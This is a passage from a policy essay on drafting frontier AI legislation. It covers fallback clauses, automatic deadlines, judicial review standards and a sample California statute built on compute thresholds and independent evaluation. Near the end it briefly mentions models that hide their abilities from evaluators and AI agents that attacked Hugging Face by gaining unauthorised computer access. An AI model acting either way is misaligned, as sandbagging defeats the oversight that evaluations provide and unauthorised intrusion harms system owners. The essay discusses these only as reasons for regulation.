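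Legislators can write a fallback that takes effect if a court strikes down a provision. A 1985 law on the federal deficit gave an official called the Comptroller General the power to decide spending cuts. Its drafters expected a challenge, so they provided that if the courts rejected this power, the cuts would take effect only if Congress passed them and the president signed. The Supreme Court rejected the power in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) and applied the fallback. A frontier AI law could do the same for its most legally vulnerable duty, publishing a summary of catastrophic risks. If a court struck down that duty, the developer would have to file the same summary confidentially with the state. A reporting duty of that kind survived in Oregon's drug-price case. The drawback is that a fallback shows judges that the legislature is willing to do without the main provision.

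### Deadlines that have consequences

A court can enforce a deadline only if the deadline binds somebody and a plaintiff can sue over it. In an executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws by 11 March 2026, but people outside the executive branch could do little to enforce that date. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department had still not published the list when the government joined xAI's suit.

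A statutory deadline is better, but a lawsuit to enforce it may take longer than the delay. Legislators can avoid the need to sue by attaching a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency misses the deadline. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned companies from burying any waste that still had no standard by 8 May 1990. This gave industry as much reason as environmentalists to want the rules on time. The agency signed the last batch on the day of the deadline.

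In Colorado, the Chamber of Commerce wanted the law's duties to start no earlier than 12 months after the final rules. That would give companies time to prepare, but a slow agency or a lawsuit against the rules could postpone the law indefinitely. A fixed start date is safer, with a simple default rule that applies until the agency acts. For example, if no agency has approved a test by the start date, the law could require the developer to use an independent evaluator's own tests. A bad default could do real damage, so this works only where legislators can write a tolerable one.

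### Telling judges how closely to look

Legislators can also specify how strictly courts should review an agency's decisions. Strict review protects companies from careless regulators, but it can make a law almost unusable. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to support a chemical ban with "substantial evidence" and to choose the least burdensome rule that would work. In 1989, after ten years of study, the agency banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), largely because the agency had not properly examined milder options. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the only type of asbestos still in use. Anthropic's draft bill would put a similar burden on the Commerce Department. A frontier AI law would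 work better if courts interpreted the law independently but asked only whether the agency's technical findings were reasonable.

A specialist court might justify closer review. Sweden's land and environment courts seat technically trained judges beside the lawyers, so that someone on the bench can question an engineer's calculations. The US Congress created a Commerce Court in 1910 to review decisions about railways, but abolished it three years later after critics accused it of favouring the companies. By then the Senate had removed one of its judges for business dealings with railways that appeared before him. An AI court would have few cases, and most of the people qualified to sit on it would have worked for the developers. Giving ordinary judges a budget for neutral technical advisers would be cheaper and easier to reverse.

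### Rewriting a weak clause

Suppose a state legislator proposes this: "A developer shall take reasonable steps to keep its models safe." The invented developer could reply that its own testing was reasonable, that nobody has defined "safe", and that no harm has occurred. A more useful version for California might read:

> 1. This section applies to a model if the chips used to train it had a total rated capacity above 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Rated capacity is the number of chips, times the seconds for which the developer assigned them to the model, times their published peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Later training of the same model counts toward the total.
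>
> 2. The developer shall not make the model available in California until an independent evaluator has had 20 working days of access to the version the developer intends to release, with and without its safety filters, and has filed its results with the attorney general. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee.
>
> 3. The developer shall instruct the evaluator to run the tests that the Department of Technology lists by 1 July each year. If the department misses that date, the previous list applies. If there is no list, the evaluator shall choose the tests.
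>
> 4. The attorney general or a district attorney may ask a court to order compliance without proving harm. A developer that releases a model early owes 1 percent of its previous year's revenue for each week until the evaluator files its results.
>
> 5. The department may change the figure in paragraph 1 by rule, to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, so that this section continues to cover the most capable models. A change applies to training that starts at least 90 days later.

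A judge could quickly apply this to the invented case. The developer's 40,000 chips had a rated capacity of about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, well above the threshold. Invoices and the scheduler's log would prove it, without any argument over whether the chips averaged 30 or 40 percent of their rated speed. A consultant's review of a spreadsheet would plainly not be enough. The penalty would be $20 million a week, about ten times the company's assumed gain from releasing a week earlier.

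The precision has drawbacks, some of them immediate. A developer whose chips averaged 60 percent of their rated speed could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and stay below the threshold, while the invented developer would fall under the rule even if it performed only 9.2 × 10²⁵. A developer that switched to 8-bit arithmetic could perform about twice as many operations without changing its legal total.

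The other drawbacks grow as the technology changes. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a model as capable as one at today's threshold would need a rated capacity of only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The department could lower the threshold to match, but in the fifth year it would reach the lowest threshold it is allowed to set, and the legislature would have to act. The 20 working days might also be too short for a model that hides its abilities, or longer than necessary once evaluators automate their work.

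The clause also covers only release, the danger its drafter had in mind, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A legislator could fix this by keeping a general duty beside the precise one and tying it to a particular harm: "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from gaining unauthorised access to other people's computers, including during training and testing." If someone invents a cheap and effective monitoring tool next year, a court can treat it as part of reasonable care without any amendment, as the judges did with the tugboats' radios. But a developer may not know exactly what the duty required until a judge has ruled, so the legislature might reasonably allow only injunctions for a first breach and reserve fines for companies that disobey them.
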